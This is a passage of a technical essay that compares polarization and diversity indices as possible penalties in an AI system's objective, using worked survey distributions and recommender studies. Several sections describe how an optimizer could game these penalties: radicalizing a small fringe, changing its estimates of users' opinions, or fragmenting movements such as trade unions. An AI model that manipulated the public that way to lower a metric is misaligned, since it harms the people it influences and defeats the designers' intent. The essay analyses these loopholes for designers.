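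Their own index uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. They prove that the cheapest way to reach the separated distribution is the obvious one, with each person going to the end on their own side. If the centre is the median, half the population goes to each end, and the separated distribution is always "split". After rescaling the answers to run from 0 to 1, let $d_k$ be the distance that person $k$ has to travel and $n$ the number of people. Then

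$$
W_p=\Big(\frac1n\sum_k d_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}
\qquad
I_p=1-2^{1/p}\,W_p
$$

The researcher chooses $p \ge 1$, and larger values give more weight to long journeys. The index is 1 for "split" and has a minimum of 0.

In "start", the median answer is "disagree". The 20 percent who strongly disagree stay where they are, and 30 of the 40 percent who disagree move one step down. The remaining 10 percent belong to the upper half and move three steps up. The neutral 20 percent move two steps up, the mild supporters one, and the strong supporters none. The average move is 1.1 steps, or 0.275 of the scale, so $I_1=1-2\times0.275=0.45$.

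| Distribution | Variance | Sarle's coefficient | $I_1$ | $I_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, mirror | 1.45 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| rearranged | 2.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| even | 2.00 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| split | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| agreement | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.29 |
| everyone strongly disagrees | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| (25, 0, 50, 0, 25) | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
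| (0, 50, 0, 50, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| (50, 0, 50, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The index fixes both faults only when $p$ is greater than 1. Two camps half a scale apart now score 0.50 instead of 1. Tightening the camps raises $I_2$ from 0.50 to 0.65 but leaves $I_1$ at 0.50. The fourth axiom permits this because it requires only that polarization not fall. With the median as its centre, $I_1$ is the mean absolute deviation from the median, one of the oldest measures of spread, divided by its highest possible value.

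Choosing $p=2$ creates a new problem, because "Agreement" scores 0.29 while a public that unanimously and strongly disagrees scores 0. Lee and Sobel consider it an advantage that the index depends on where a consensus lies, citing research showing that opinions near the ends of a scale are more stable. This may be a good reason when describing a population, but in a penalty the dependence is perverse, because an AI system could lower its penalty by making a neutral public unanimously extreme.

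The choice of centre matters just as much. Lee and Sobel allow researchers to use the neutral answer instead of the median. If everyone strongly disagrees, the separated version of the distribution is then identical to the distribution itself, and the index takes its highest value. The same unanimous public would get the lowest value if the median were the centre.

They applied the median version to an online survey from the winter of 2020–21 that asked people in 11 countries to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that governments should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. The United States and the United Kingdom were the most polarized, and China, India and France were the least. France was more polarized than China at $p=1$ but less so at $p=2$, partly because Chinese answers clustered more tightly on both sides of the median.

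The researchers who ran the survey judged from the charts that Australia, Brazil and Colombia were less polarized than the US and the UK. With 1,000 to 1,500 respondents per country, only Australia was significantly less polarized than those two at $p=1$. If samples of that size can't reliably separate Brazil from the US, they won't reliably detect the effect of one AI system on one country in a year. The penalty would mostly reflect sampling noise unless the system's effect were very large or the surveys much bigger.

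### Opposite verdicts on the same process

Lee and Sobel treat insensitivity to distance as a fault, but Musco and colleagues consider it desirable in a measure. They require that multiplying everyone's distance from the mean by the same number leave polarization unchanged. They reason that groups are defined by relative differences, so two camps are distinct if the gap between them is large compared with the differences inside them.

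They tested this idea on the DeGroot model, one of the oldest models of how opinions spread. Each person in a network has a numerical opinion and, in each round, replaces it with the average of their contacts' opinions. In a connected network, apart from a few special cases, opinions converge to a single value, so the variance falls to zero.

Sarle's coefficient can stay at 1 while two camps converge. Suppose half the population is at 1 and half at 5, and in each round people give 90 percent weight to their own camp's position and 10 percent to the other's. The gap between the camps shrinks by a fifth each round. After 20 rounds it is less than 0.05, and the variance has fallen from 4 to about 0.0005. The coefficient is still 1 because the population still holds exactly two positions.

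In larger networks, the coefficient can rise. Differences fade faster within close-knit communities than between them, so the remaining disagreement is increasingly between communities. Musco and colleagues prove that the distribution settles into a shape that depends on the network and, under mild conditions, not on anyone's initial opinion. They simulated 1,000 people in five communities, where two people in the same community were ten times as likely to be connected as two people in different ones. The coefficient rose from about 1/3 to 0.658 for each of five random sets of starting opinions. It also rose in all but five of 100 Facebook college networks, with a median final value of 0.917 across the 100.

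They conclude that researchers should stop using variance in such models. Many people feel that society is becoming more polarized, and variance in the DeGroot model can't reproduce this, while the coefficient can. They also cite evidence that people's impressions of polarization follow the group structure of opinions more closely than the absolute differences between them. But the mismatch could equally come from the model. Real people don't keep averaging their opinions until they all agree, and other models, in which people stay attached to their first opinions, avoid the problem without a new index. The high coefficients also describe differences that eventually become too small for any survey to detect.

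A penalty is safer if it uses an index that falls as people's opinions converge, as variance and $I_1$ do. If the DeGroot model is right, what an AI system says to its users at the start has no long-run effect on Sarle's coefficient, so the system could lower it only by continuing to intervene or by changing who talks to whom. A penalty based on this coefficient would not reward a chatbot for helping two hostile camps settle nearly all their differences.

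### The pressure on each person

An optimizer doesn't treat everybody alike, and the derivative of the index shows where it will concentrate. If $x_i$ is the opinion of person $i$ among $n$ people, then

$$\frac{\partial \sigma^2}{\partial x_i}=\frac{2\,(x_i-\mu)}{n}$$

The pressure on each person is proportional to their distance from the mean. In "start", a strong supporter is 2.5 steps from the mean and a mild opponent only 0.5, so the system gains five times as much from a tiny shift in the supporter's opinion. The pattern is similar for whole steps on the scale. Moving 1 percent of the population from "strongly agree" to "agree" lowers the variance by 0.04. Moving 1 percent from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" lowers it by 0.02, and moving 1 percent from neutral to "disagree" has almost no effect.

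The mean lies closer to the majority, so the pressure is strongest on committed members of the minority, such as early campaigners for an unpopular reform.

How far the system follows this pressure depends on how hard people are to persuade. Starnini and colleagues describe a "polarity effect", in which people with more extreme opinions are less likely to change them. If strong supporters were more than twice as hard to move one step as strong opponents, the system would do better to start with the opponents. But if everyone were equally easy to move, following the derivative would close the same fraction of each person's distance from the mean, so the distribution would shrink towards 2.5 without changing shape. As in the DeGroot pattern, the variance would fall to zero while Sarle's coefficient stayed at 0.57.

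Under the mean absolute deviation from the median, and hence under $I_1$, the pressure is the same for everyone who isn't at the median. Under $I_2$, it is almost the reverse of the pressure under variance. Moving 1 percent of the "start" population from neutral to "disagree" lowers $I_2$ by 0.006, about five times as much as moving the same number from "strongly agree" to "agree", so the system would try to move the undecided and leave the extremists alone.

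Used as a penalty, Sarle's coefficient can reward a system for creating and maintaining a small, balanced fringe of extremists at both ends of the scale. In the distribution (0, 10, 80, 10, 0), most people are neutral, the rest hold mild views, and the coefficient is 0.20. If a fifth of the people with mild views on each side became extreme, the distribution would be (2, 8, 80, 8, 2). The variance would rise from 0.20 to 0.32, but the coefficient would fall to 0.13, because a few people far from the mean increase kurtosis.

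### Recommenders that penalize or track spread

Researchers have already built several of these measures into recommender systems. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2019) used variance directly as an objective. They took 1,000 users and the 1,000 most frequently rated films from the MovieLens site. 11 percent of the possible ratings were known, and a standard algorithm predicted the rest. They defined polarization as the variance of a film's predicted ratings across users, averaged over all films.

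They left the algorithm unchanged and added invented users to its data, adjusting these users' ratings step by step to lower the variance. Adding ten invented users, or 1 percent, cut the variance from 0.55 to 0.29. The error on known ratings rose only from 0.80 to 0.83, but the top recommendation changed for 84 percent of users. Oddly, the invented users who reduced disagreement had extreme tastes themselves, with most of their ratings at one end or the other of the permitted range.

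The variance fell in the algorithm's predictions, which does not mean that users disagreed less. The known ratings of the film *Patch Adams* had two peaks, at 2 and 4. Before the intervention, the predictions ranged more widely than the ratings, and correcting this was probably an improvement. But afterwards the predictions had a single peak, although the people who had rated the film were as divided as before. An AI company that estimated its users' opinions with a model could likewise lower its penalty by changing the estimates.

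The choice of model also had a large effect on the variance, even before any optimization. Two versions of the algorithm had nearly the same prediction error, 0.87 and 0.90, but the variance was 0.20 in one and 0.55 in the other. Rastegarpanah and colleagues used the lower-variance version to test the opposite goal, raising the variance, because they also considered it undesirable for everyone to get very similar predictions. It is sensible to guard against too little variance, which a one-sided penalty does not do.

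*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale et al., 2024) penalizes extremity instead of spread. Opinions in its simulation run from −1 to 1. Anyone between −0.5 and 0.5 adds nothing to the penalty, and anyone outside this range adds the square of their distance from it. If the five survey answers are spaced evenly from −1 to 1, only the two end answers add to the penalty. The average penalty per person is then 0.075 for "start" and "mirror", 0.10 for "even", 0.15 for "rearranged" and 0.25 for "split". A public that unanimously and strongly agrees also gets 0.25, although its variance is zero. This penalty therefore discourages moving everyone to the same extreme, which is one of the worst ways to satisfy a variance penalty, but it also penalizes every strong opinion, including strong opposition to something terrible.

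Chandrasekaran and colleagues' recommender observes only clicks while it runs, and it estimates opinions from them with a small neural network. They trained this network beforehand on simulated users who had reported their opinions. The recommender also learns how a recommendation to one person affects others. In 50 trials with 15 simulated users, accounting for these influences lowered the polarization penalty by about 9.3 percent and raised engagement by about 1.3 percent, compared with a version that treated each user separately. Giving the penalty more weight reduced engagement only slightly. They acknowledge that this is partly because about half the users readily clicked on moderate content, and they would expect a larger loss if everyone preferred extremes. Fifteen users are also too few to show whether the method would work on a real platform.

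Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, tracked spread without penalizing it. In their model, 500 users scroll through an endless feed and gradually adopt the opinions in what they watch. Their two measures are twice the mean absolute deviation and the average squared opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, which equals the variance when the mean is zero. They ran every setting 50 times, starting with opinions either clustered around neutral or distributed with two peaks.

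When the recommender strongly favoured content that each user was likely to enjoy, the neutral population became more polarized. At the stronger settings, the mean absolute deviation rose by about 34 percent and the average squared opinion by about 69 percent. In the population that began with two peaks, both measures fell. A penalty on increases would therefore apply to the recommender in the neutral population but not in the two-peaked one, even though the algorithm was identical. Part of the reason for the difference is that both measures had less room to rise in the two-peaked population.

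The number of available viewpoints also mattered. With only the two extreme positions, both populations became much more polarized. With three to nine positions, spread fell substantially, especially when one was neutral. In those runs a single item typically went viral and drew everyone's opinion towards it. Davidson and Ye present viral content as an effective way to reduce polarization, and it lowers their measures because almost everyone is watching the same thing. In their model, it helps that the viral item is usually neutral.

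## Esteban–Ray polarization

In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index that, unlike variance and other measures of spread, takes direct account of how many people share a position. They were studying incomes and wanted to help predict social conflict. They reasoned that distance between people leads to strikes, protests or revolts only if those people also feel part of a group, so the index is highest when a population consists of large groups that are far apart.

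Researchers now also apply the index to opinions, and it comes closer than variance to what most people mean by a polarized public. But it has a drawback as a penalty, because an AI system can often lower the index by breaking up a group, even if some of the group's members become more extreme.

### Identification and alienation

The index starts from what one person feels towards another. Alienation is the tension towards the other person, and it equals the distance between their positions, $|x_i-x_j|$. Identification is the pull of the person's own group. It equals $p_i^{\alpha}$, where $p_i$ is the group's share of the population and $\alpha$ sets how strongly size matters. Multiplying the two gives the person's effective antagonism:

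$$p_i^{\alpha}\,|x_i-x_j|$$

In the "start" distribution, a mild opponent belongs to a group of 40 percent and is three steps away from a strong supporter. With $\alpha=1$, the opponent's antagonism towards the supporter is therefore $0.4\times3=1.2$. The supporter's antagonism towards the opponent is only $0.1\times3=0.3$, because strong supporters make up 10 percent of people.

The index adds up these antagonisms over all pairs of people. A fraction $p_i\,p_j$ of the pairs consists of someone at position $i$ facing someone at position $j$, so the total is

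$$P=K\sum_i\sum_j p_i^{1+\alpha}\,p_j\,|x_i-x_j|$$

The constant $K>0$ only sets the units. The exponent is $1+\alpha$ because a group's size counts once for its number of members and again for how strongly each member identifies with the group.

When $\alpha=0$, the index no longer includes identification and is the average gap between two random people, which is also the basis of the Gini coefficient of income inequality. Esteban and Ray's axioms require $\alpha$ to be above 0 and at most about 1.6. In the table, $K$ is set so that "split" scores 1, which gives $K=1$ when $\alpha=1$ and positions run from 1 to 5.

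| Distribution | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=1.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, mirror | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| even | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| rearranged | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| split | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\alpha=0$, "even" is four fifths as polarized as "split", and at $\alpha=1$ it is less than a third as polarized. Above an $\alpha$ of about 1.35, "start" becomes more polarized than "even", because "start" has a group of 40 percent while "even" has no group above 20 percent. If a designer penalizes increases in the index, the choice of $\alpha$ therefore determines whether a shift from "start" to "even" is penalized.

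Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, split the index into three factors. They did this for incomes, but the same algebra works for shares on an opinion scale:

$$P=K\times\text{average alienation}\times\text{average identification}\times(1+\rho)$$

Average alienation is the average gap between two random people's answers. At $\alpha=1$, average identification is the chance that two random people give the same answer. The term $\rho$ is positive when people in large groups tend to be farther than average from everyone else, and negative when they tend to be closer.

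For "start" the factors are 1.30, 0.26 and 0.86. The last is below 1 because the largest group, at "disagree", is the closest to everyone else. "Rearranged" has the same shares, so its average identification is the same, but its average gap is 1.78 and its largest group is at one end, which brings the last factor to almost exactly 1. A system can lower the index through any of the three factors, by bringing people closer together, scattering them over more positions, or moving the large groups towards the middle.

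### Condition H and the three axioms

The 1994 paper considers only indices that add up antagonisms between pairs of people, and then requires such an index to have four properties.

Condition H requires that if one population is at least as polarized as another, it must remain so when both grow by the same factor. With $\alpha=1$ and headcounts instead of shares, a town of 100 people distributed like "start" scores 290,000 and one distributed like "even" scores 320,000. If both towns grow to 1,000 people, both scores become a thousand times larger, so their order stays the same. The condition rules out, for instance, a sense of identity that jumps once a group reaches 1,000 members.

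Axiom 1 concerns one large group and, some way off, two much smaller groups of equal size that are close to each other. If the small groups merge at the midpoint between them, polarization must rise. For example, if 80 percent of people strongly disagree, 10 percent are neutral and 10 percent strongly agree, merging the two small groups at "agree" raises the index at $\alpha=1$ from 0.436 to 0.48. The average gap falls from 1.00 to 0.96, so no index with $\alpha=0$ can satisfy this axiom. Variance also falls, from 1.64 to 1.44.

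Under Axiom 2, if a group lies between a large group at one end and a smaller group at the other, and is nearer to the smaller one, polarization must rise when it moves further from the large group. For example, if 50 percent of people are at 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, 20 percent are at 6 and 30 percent are at 10, moving the middle group from 6 to 8 raises the index from 1.74 to 1.82.

Axiom 3 requires polarization to rise when people leave a central group in equal numbers for two equal groups at the ends. Moving from (25, 0, 50, 0, 25) to (30, 0, 40, 0, 30), for example, raises the index from 0.50 to 0.55. This axiom sets the upper limit on $\alpha$. At $\alpha=2$ the same move would lower the index from 0.188 to 0.185, because the shrinking of the large central group would outweigh the growth of the groups at the ends.

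Esteban and Ray claimed that only the indices given by their formula have all four properties. *A characterization of the Esteban–Ray polarization measures* (Kawada, Nakamura and Sunada, 2018) gives a counterexample and repairs the theorem by strengthening Axiom 1, without changing the formula.

### The continuous version

The formula treats two people as members of the same group only if their positions are identical. If half of the strong opponents in "split" moved from 1 to 1.001, an imperceptible change, the index would fall from 1 to 0.75, because a camp of 50 percent would count as two groups of 25 percent. Duclos and colleagues call this an unpleasant discontinuity. It is also why the index can change so much when a survey offers more finely graded answers.

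They replace the shares with a density $f(x)$, a smooth curve that is high where many people have similar positions:

$$P_\alpha(f)=\int\!\!\int f(x)^{1+\alpha}\,f(y)\,|y-x|\,dy\,dx$$

To estimate the curve from a survey, they count each respondent towards the density at nearby positions as well as at the respondent's own. Tiny differences between answers then matter much less, but the researcher has to choose how far "nearby" extends.

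New axioms for this setting narrow the range of $\alpha$ to between 0.25 and 1. Both limits come from squeezing a group, that is, moving all its members proportionally closer to the group's average. Squeezing reduces the distances within the group but increases identification, because more people end up in the same place. When a population has three separate groups and the two outer ones are squeezed, polarization must not fall, which requires $\alpha\ge0.25$ so that identification has enough weight. When the whole population is a single group, squeezing it must not raise polarization, which requires $\alpha\le1$.

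Multiplying everyone's distance from the population average by $\lambda$ multiplies the continuous index by $\lambda^{1-\alpha}$. Halving all the distances lowers the index by about 41 percent at $\alpha=0.25$ and leaves it unchanged at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=1$, a chatbot that halved every disagreement in a country would therefore get no reduction in its penalty. Sarle's coefficient has the same problem when two camps converge.

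Duclos and colleagues do not think a satisfactory measure has to behave this way, and they prefer to allow a range of values for $\alpha$. However, in *Comparing Polarization Measures*, Esteban and Ray (2010) describe an additional axiom that permits only $\alpha=1$. Suppose a very small group and a larger one are equally far from the largest group. The axiom requires that moving people from the very small group to the larger one never reduce polarization. This is plausible enough for predicting conflict, but the reward for reconciliation seems more important for a penalty, and it favours a lower $\alpha$.

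Household income data from 21 countries show that the index measures something that inequality indices do not. When the countries are ranked from lowest to highest around 1990, the Czech Republic comes first in inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, but eleventh in polarization at $\alpha=1$. The United States comes nineteenth in inequality but only ninth in polarization, because its incomes were spread widely without much clustering. About 90 percent of the comparisons between countries were statistically significant. The national samples ranged from about 1,800 households to 66,000, and most were much larger than those in Lee and Sobel's vaccination data.

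### A wider family of indices

The 1994 theorem also depends on a technical assumption about people, namely that they are infinitely divisible. A group can have any positive size, even a thousandth of a person. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, drop this assumption and require every group to have at least one member. With suitably adapted axioms, they obtain a wider family of indices:

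$$P=K\sum_i\sum_j p_i^{1+\alpha}\,p_j\,f(|x_i-x_j|)$$

Here $f$ can be any continuous function that is 0 at distance 0, never decreases and is convex, meaning that each further step of distance adds at least as much alienation as the one before. Both distance and squared distance qualify.

With squared distance, merging two small groups can lower the index. Suppose $\alpha=1$, with a large group at 0 and two equal small groups at 9 and 11. Merging the small groups at 10 strengthens their identification but lowers their combined squared distance from the large group, from $81+121=202$ to $100+100=200$. As the small groups shrink, the gain from identification shrinks faster than the loss from distance, so merging raises the index only if each small group is larger than about 1 percent of the large group.

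Axiom 1 applies only to groups that are close enough together, and starting from 9.9 and 10.1 instead would make the loss much smaller. No single distance is close enough for all groups if they can be arbitrarily small, but such a distance always exists if every group has at least one member.

Crespo and Raventós-Pujol also show how each requirement restricts the index. Among indices that add up antagonisms, Condition H holds exactly when antagonism is $p_i^{\alpha}$ times a function $f$ of distance. Given that form, Axiom 1 holds exactly when $\alpha>0$, and Axiom 2 exactly when $f$ is convex. Axiom 3 restricts $\alpha$ and $f$ jointly. Any $\alpha$ up to about 1.6 satisfies it for every convex $f$, and with squared distance $\alpha$ can go up to about 1.9. A designer can therefore give up one axiom and keep the others. For example, if people feel no more hostile towards someone eight steps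 away than six, $f$ should level off, which violates only Axiom 2.

Their main argument for the wider family is a pair of societies that the classical index ranks against intuition. The first has three equal groups, one at each end and one in the centre. In the second, the central group has split and moved almost all the way to the ends, leaving two camps. One would expect the second society to be more polarized, but the classical index ranks the first higher once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.3.

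A similar pair on a scale from 0 to 1 shows the size of the effect at $\alpha=1$ and $K=1$. Three groups of one third each, at 0, 0.5 and 1, score 0.148. If half of the central group moves to 0.1 and the other half to 0.9, the score falls to 0.137. With squared distance, the score rises from 0.111 to 0.126 because the long distances between the camps count for more.

Squared distance is an improvement, but it does not remove the cause. If the newcomers moved the last tenth of the scale and joined the groups at the ends, both versions of the index would jump to 0.25. Almost half of the polarization would therefore depend on a difference that hardly anyone would consider important. In another example by Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, squared distance gives the expected ranking only for $\alpha$ below about 1.45.

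### When a group breaks up

Under Axiom 1, merging two small neighbouring groups must raise polarization, so splitting a small group into two neighbouring halves must lower it. In the earlier example, 20 percent of people agreed and 80 percent strongly disagreed. If half of those who agreed become neutral and the other half come to strongly agree, the index falls from 0.48 to 0.436, even though a tenth of the population has moved to the opposite extreme from the majority.

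In *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a central group splits. A quarter of the population starts at 0, half at 0.5 and a quarter at 1. Then 10 percent of the population moves from 0.5 to 0.4 and another 10 percent moves from 0.5 to 0.6, leaving 30 percent at 0.5. Nobody has moved closer to the average opinion, and the variance rises slightly, from 0.125 to 0.127. Aranda and colleagues report that the Esteban–Ray index at $\alpha=0.8$ falls from about 0.53 to 0.44. If $K$ is set so that an even split between 0 and 1 scores 1, the formula gives a slightly larger fall, from 0.54 to 0.43.

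This fall comes entirely from the centre. The antagonism of people at the two ends adds 0.29 to the index both before and after, while the contribution of everyone else drops from 0.25 to 0.14. People in the centre are now on average a little further from others, but they belong to smaller groups. Squaring the distance doesn't solve this problem either, because it only reduces the fall from 20 percent to 17 percent.

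Esteban and Ray defend this kind of behaviour in their 2010 comparison. They cite the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who argued that a society with a few large groups has fewer divisions than a fragmented one, but that its divisions run through the whole society. Breaking up the groups may then reduce tension. Esteban and Ray prove that their continuous index can fall when people move from two inner groups to two outer ones, and they consider this a reasonable property for a measure of polarization.

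For example, two equal camps on the five-point scale start at "disagree" and "agree", and a growing share of each moves to the extreme on its own side.

| Share of each camp that is extreme | Distribution | Variance | Esteban–Ray, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 50, 0, 50, 0) | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| a fifth | (10, 40, 0, 40, 10) | 1.6 | 0.42 |
| half | (25, 25, 0, 25, 25) | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| three fifths | (30, 20, 0, 20, 30) | 2.8 | 0.49 |
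| all | (50, 0, 0, 0, 50) | 4.0 | 1.00 |

The index falls from 0.50 to its minimum of 0.41 when a third of each camp has become extreme, and it doesn't return to 0.50 until about 62 percent has. At $\alpha=1$, this initial fall occurs whenever the extremists are closer to the rest of their own camp than the two camps are to each other, which is true of most political disputes.

Measures of bipolarization are supposed to rule this out. Under Lee and Sobel's third axiom, for example, polarization must not fall when people on one side move further towards their own end. But these measures can miss groups that don't fit a two-camp pattern. Esteban and Ray consider a population spread evenly over an interval that then gathers into several equally spaced clusters. Their continuous index rises for any number of clusters, while Michael Wolfson's older bipolarization measure falls when the number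 is odd, because one cluster is then in the middle.

Their defence of fragmentation makes sense for ethnic groups or parties that compete for power, since the members of a breakaway group may stop cooperating with the rest. It is weaker for answers on an opinion scale. People who disagree with a policy and people who strongly disagree with it will usually vote the same way in a referendum and march in the same demonstration, but the index treats them as having no shared identity.

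### Minimal Effort to Consensus

Aranda and colleagues propose an alternative that starts from a different idea. They define polarization as the least effort needed to bring everyone to a single position. If $y$ is that position, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEC}=\min_y\sum_i p_i^{\,a}\,|x_i-y|^{\,b}$$

with $a$ and $b$ both at least 1. The exponent $a$ gives extra weight to large groups and corresponds to $1+\alpha$ in the Esteban–Ray index. The exponent $b$ makes long moves more than proportionally costly, on the grounds that a large change of opinion can mean leaving one's group.

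When $a=b=1$, the minimizing meeting point is the median, and the measure is the mean absolute deviation from it. For "start", the median is "disagree" and the measure is 0.9 steps per person. When $a=1$ and $b=2$, the minimizing meeting point is the mean, and the measure is the variance. When $a>1$, the measure also satisfies all three of Esteban and Ray's axioms.

It also rises in the central-split case. Because the distribution is symmetric, the consensus that takes the least effort to reach is in the centre, and the people already there require no effort, however many they are. If some of them leave, bringing them back adds to the effort required.

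Other kinds of fragmentation can still lower it. In an example by Aranda and colleagues, 40 people are at 0.25 and 60 are at 0.75, and $k$ of the 60 move to the extreme at 1. With $a=b=2$, and headcounts instead of shares, the measure starts at 276.9. If one person moves it falls to 274.2, and if all 60 move it rises to 461.5. The change has the same sign as the polynomial

$$325k^3-39{,}000k^2+5{,}050{,}000k-76{,}800{,}000$$

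which is 0 at $k\approx17.2$. This is the tipping point. If fewer than 17.2 of the 60 become extreme, measured polarization falls, and if more do, it rises. The measure is lowest when 9 have moved. The reason is the same as for the Esteban–Ray index, since 51 people together with 9 others count for less than 60 in one place. With $a=1$ this doesn't happen and even the first move raises the measure, but the measure then fails Axiom 1.

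Any formula that satisfies Axiom 1 has this conflict, because the reward for dividing small groups is the same axiom applied in reverse. A designer who wants the penalty to rise when like-minded people form a bloc must accept that it will fall when some blocs dissolve.

The position of the consensus that takes the least effort to reach is useful in itself, since it shows where an optimizer would push people. Aranda and colleagues prove that with only two groups, the smaller one always bears more of the total effort. If 40 percent of people are at one end and 60 percent at the other, the minority accounts for 69 percent of the effort at $a=b=2$ and all of it at $a=b=1$.

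### What a penalty on the index rewards

Complete consensus gives the lowest score, as it does with variance, but is rarely possible, so smaller changes that lower the index matter more in practice.

Suppose an AI system persuades 1 percent of the "split" public to leave the strong opponents' camp. At $\alpha=1$ the index falls by about 0.02, and the fall is almost the same whether these people become mild opponents, neutral or mild supporters. The average gap hardly changes, from 2 to 1.9998 if they become mild opponents. Nearly all of the reward therefore comes from making the camp smaller rather than from bringing the two sides together.

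The system would also have a reason to stop before everyone in the extreme camps had adopted milder views. The table of moderate and extreme camps, read from the bottom up, shows how the index changes as the strong opponents and strong supporters in "split" become more moderate. It falls from 1.00 to 0.41 when two thirds of each camp have done so, but would rise to 0.50 if the rest followed, so the system would gain by keeping them extreme. Under a penalty on increases, if the baseline is two moderate camps, the system could radicalize up to 62 percent of each without being penalized, even though radicalizing that many nearly triples the variance.

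Bringing groups closer lowers the index, and in many cases a system would do that. In "start", the most effective single step is to persuade strong supporters to become mild ones, as under variance. But discouraging people from agreeing with one another also lowers the index, and it may be easier. A system could give the members of a movement slightly different arguments, so that some drifted towards compromise and others towards more radical demands. Duclos and colleagues explain that they included identification because alienated people need others on their side before they can protest effectively. A penalty on the index would therefore favour a public that finds it harder to organize, and it would weaken groups such as trade unions and civil rights campaigns as well as hostile factions.

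One partial remedy is to count people with similar opinions as members of the same group. Duclos and colleagues discuss such a "window of identification", within which people regard one another as alike. If people identify with everyone whose answer is at most one step from their own, and the distances stay as they are, two moderate camps score 0.50, two camps that are half moderate and half extreme score 0.88, and "split" scores 1. The system then no longer gains by leaving some people extreme. However, Axiom 1 no longer holds for groups within a step of each other, and the designer has to choose the width of the window. A system could still weaken a group by scattering its members more widely than the window. Adding a second penalty, on increases in variance, would discourage this when the members spread outwards, but not when they drift towards the middle.

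## Entropy and Simpson diversity

The two most common diversity indices are Shannon entropy and the Gini–Simpson index. Both are highest when every position has equal support. When an AI system spreads the members of a movement over several positions, a diversity index usually rises, while Esteban–Ray polarization can fall. Polarization penalties discourage increases, but a designer would normally penalize falls in diversity, to stop a system from making everyone think alike.

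Neither entropy nor Simpson diversity depends on where the positions lie, so an AI system can polarize the public without lowering either one. The usual corrections account for the distance between positions, but some of them reward a system for dividing people into two extreme camps.

### Shannon entropy, Gini–Simpson and Hill numbers

The two indices are

$$
H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i
\qquad
G=1-\sum_i p_i^2
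$$

Entropy, $H$, is the average of $-\ln p_i$ over everyone in the population, so people with rarer opinions contribute more. In "start", a strong supporter contributes $-\ln 0.1=2.30$ and a mild opponent 0.92, and the population average is 1.471. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Positions that nobody holds add nothing.

The Gini–Simpson index, $G$, is the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. It equals one minus the average identification in the Esteban–Ray index at $\alpha=1$. In "start", two random people give the same answer with probability 0.26, so $G=0.74$.

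Hill numbers turn both indices into an effective number of opinions:

$$D_q=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

If five positions are equally common, $D_q$ is 5 for every $q$. At $q=0$, $D_q$ is the number of positions with any supporters. The formula is undefined at $q=1$, but $D_q$ approaches $e^H$ as $q$ approaches 1. At $q=2$, $D_q$ is $1/(1-G)$, and as $q$ grows without limit, it approaches one divided by the largest share.

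| Distribution | Entropy | Gini–Simpson | $D_0$ | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $D_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, mirror, rearranged | 1.471 | 0.74 | 5 | 4.35 | 3.85 | 2.5 |
| even | 1.609 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| split | 0.693 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| agreement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*How to partition diversity* (2014) credits the ecologist Lou Jost with the argument that diversity measures should always be effective numbers. For example, when ten equally common opinions merge in pairs into five, diversity halves and so does the effective number, but the Gini–Simpson index falls only from 0.90 to 0.80. A penalty that tolerated falls of up to 15 percent in this index would therefore allow the merger.

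The value of $q$ determines how much rare opinions count. Three equal camps have an effective number of 3 at every $q$. "Start" is more diverse than the three camps at $q=0$, where its small groups count fully, but less diverse at $q=\infty$, where only its largest group matters. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, treat this change in ranking as a real disagreement about what diversity means, and recommend plotting the result for every $q$. (They also call $D_2$ the "Gini–Simpson index", so it helps to check which version a paper uses.) A plot is less useful for a penalty, which needs a single number.

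### The same shares in different places

"Start" and "rearranged" have the same entropy and Gini–Simpson index, but the variance of "rearranged" is 80 percent higher, and its Esteban–Ray polarization at $\alpha=1$ is 0.46 instead of 0.29. An AI system penalized for lowering either diversity index could therefore double the share of people who strongly disagree without incurring a penalty.

Ecologists want a diversity index to stay the same when the species are listed in a different order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists this property among their axioms as "permutation symmetry". It makes sense for species, because any order is arbitrary, but the answers on an opinion scale have a meaningful order.

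With "start" as the baseline, a penalty on falls in entropy would be 0.78 for "split", 1.47 for "agreement" and zero for the other examples. As with the penalty on absolute change, the system would be penalized almost twice as much for bringing the public to agreement as for splitting it.

It isn't obvious whether an AI system's objective should reward or penalize entropy, because people usually regard polarization as bad and diversity as good, and higher entropy can indicate more of both. In *Measures of Polarization and Diversity*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues distinguish ten senses in which a population can be polarized or diverse, and in eight of them polarization and diversity rise together. One of the eight is equality of group sizes, which they measure by dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups. If each occupied position is a group, "split" and "even" both score 1,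 the maximum.

The two exceptions concern how unified each group is and how closely people's opinions on different topics are linked. Both raise polarization and lower diversity.

### What a reward for entropy favours

The derivatives show what a system would do if its designers rewarded diversity:

$$
\frac{\partial H}{\partial p_i}=-\ln p_i-1
\qquad
\frac{\partial G}{\partial p_i}=-2p_i
$$

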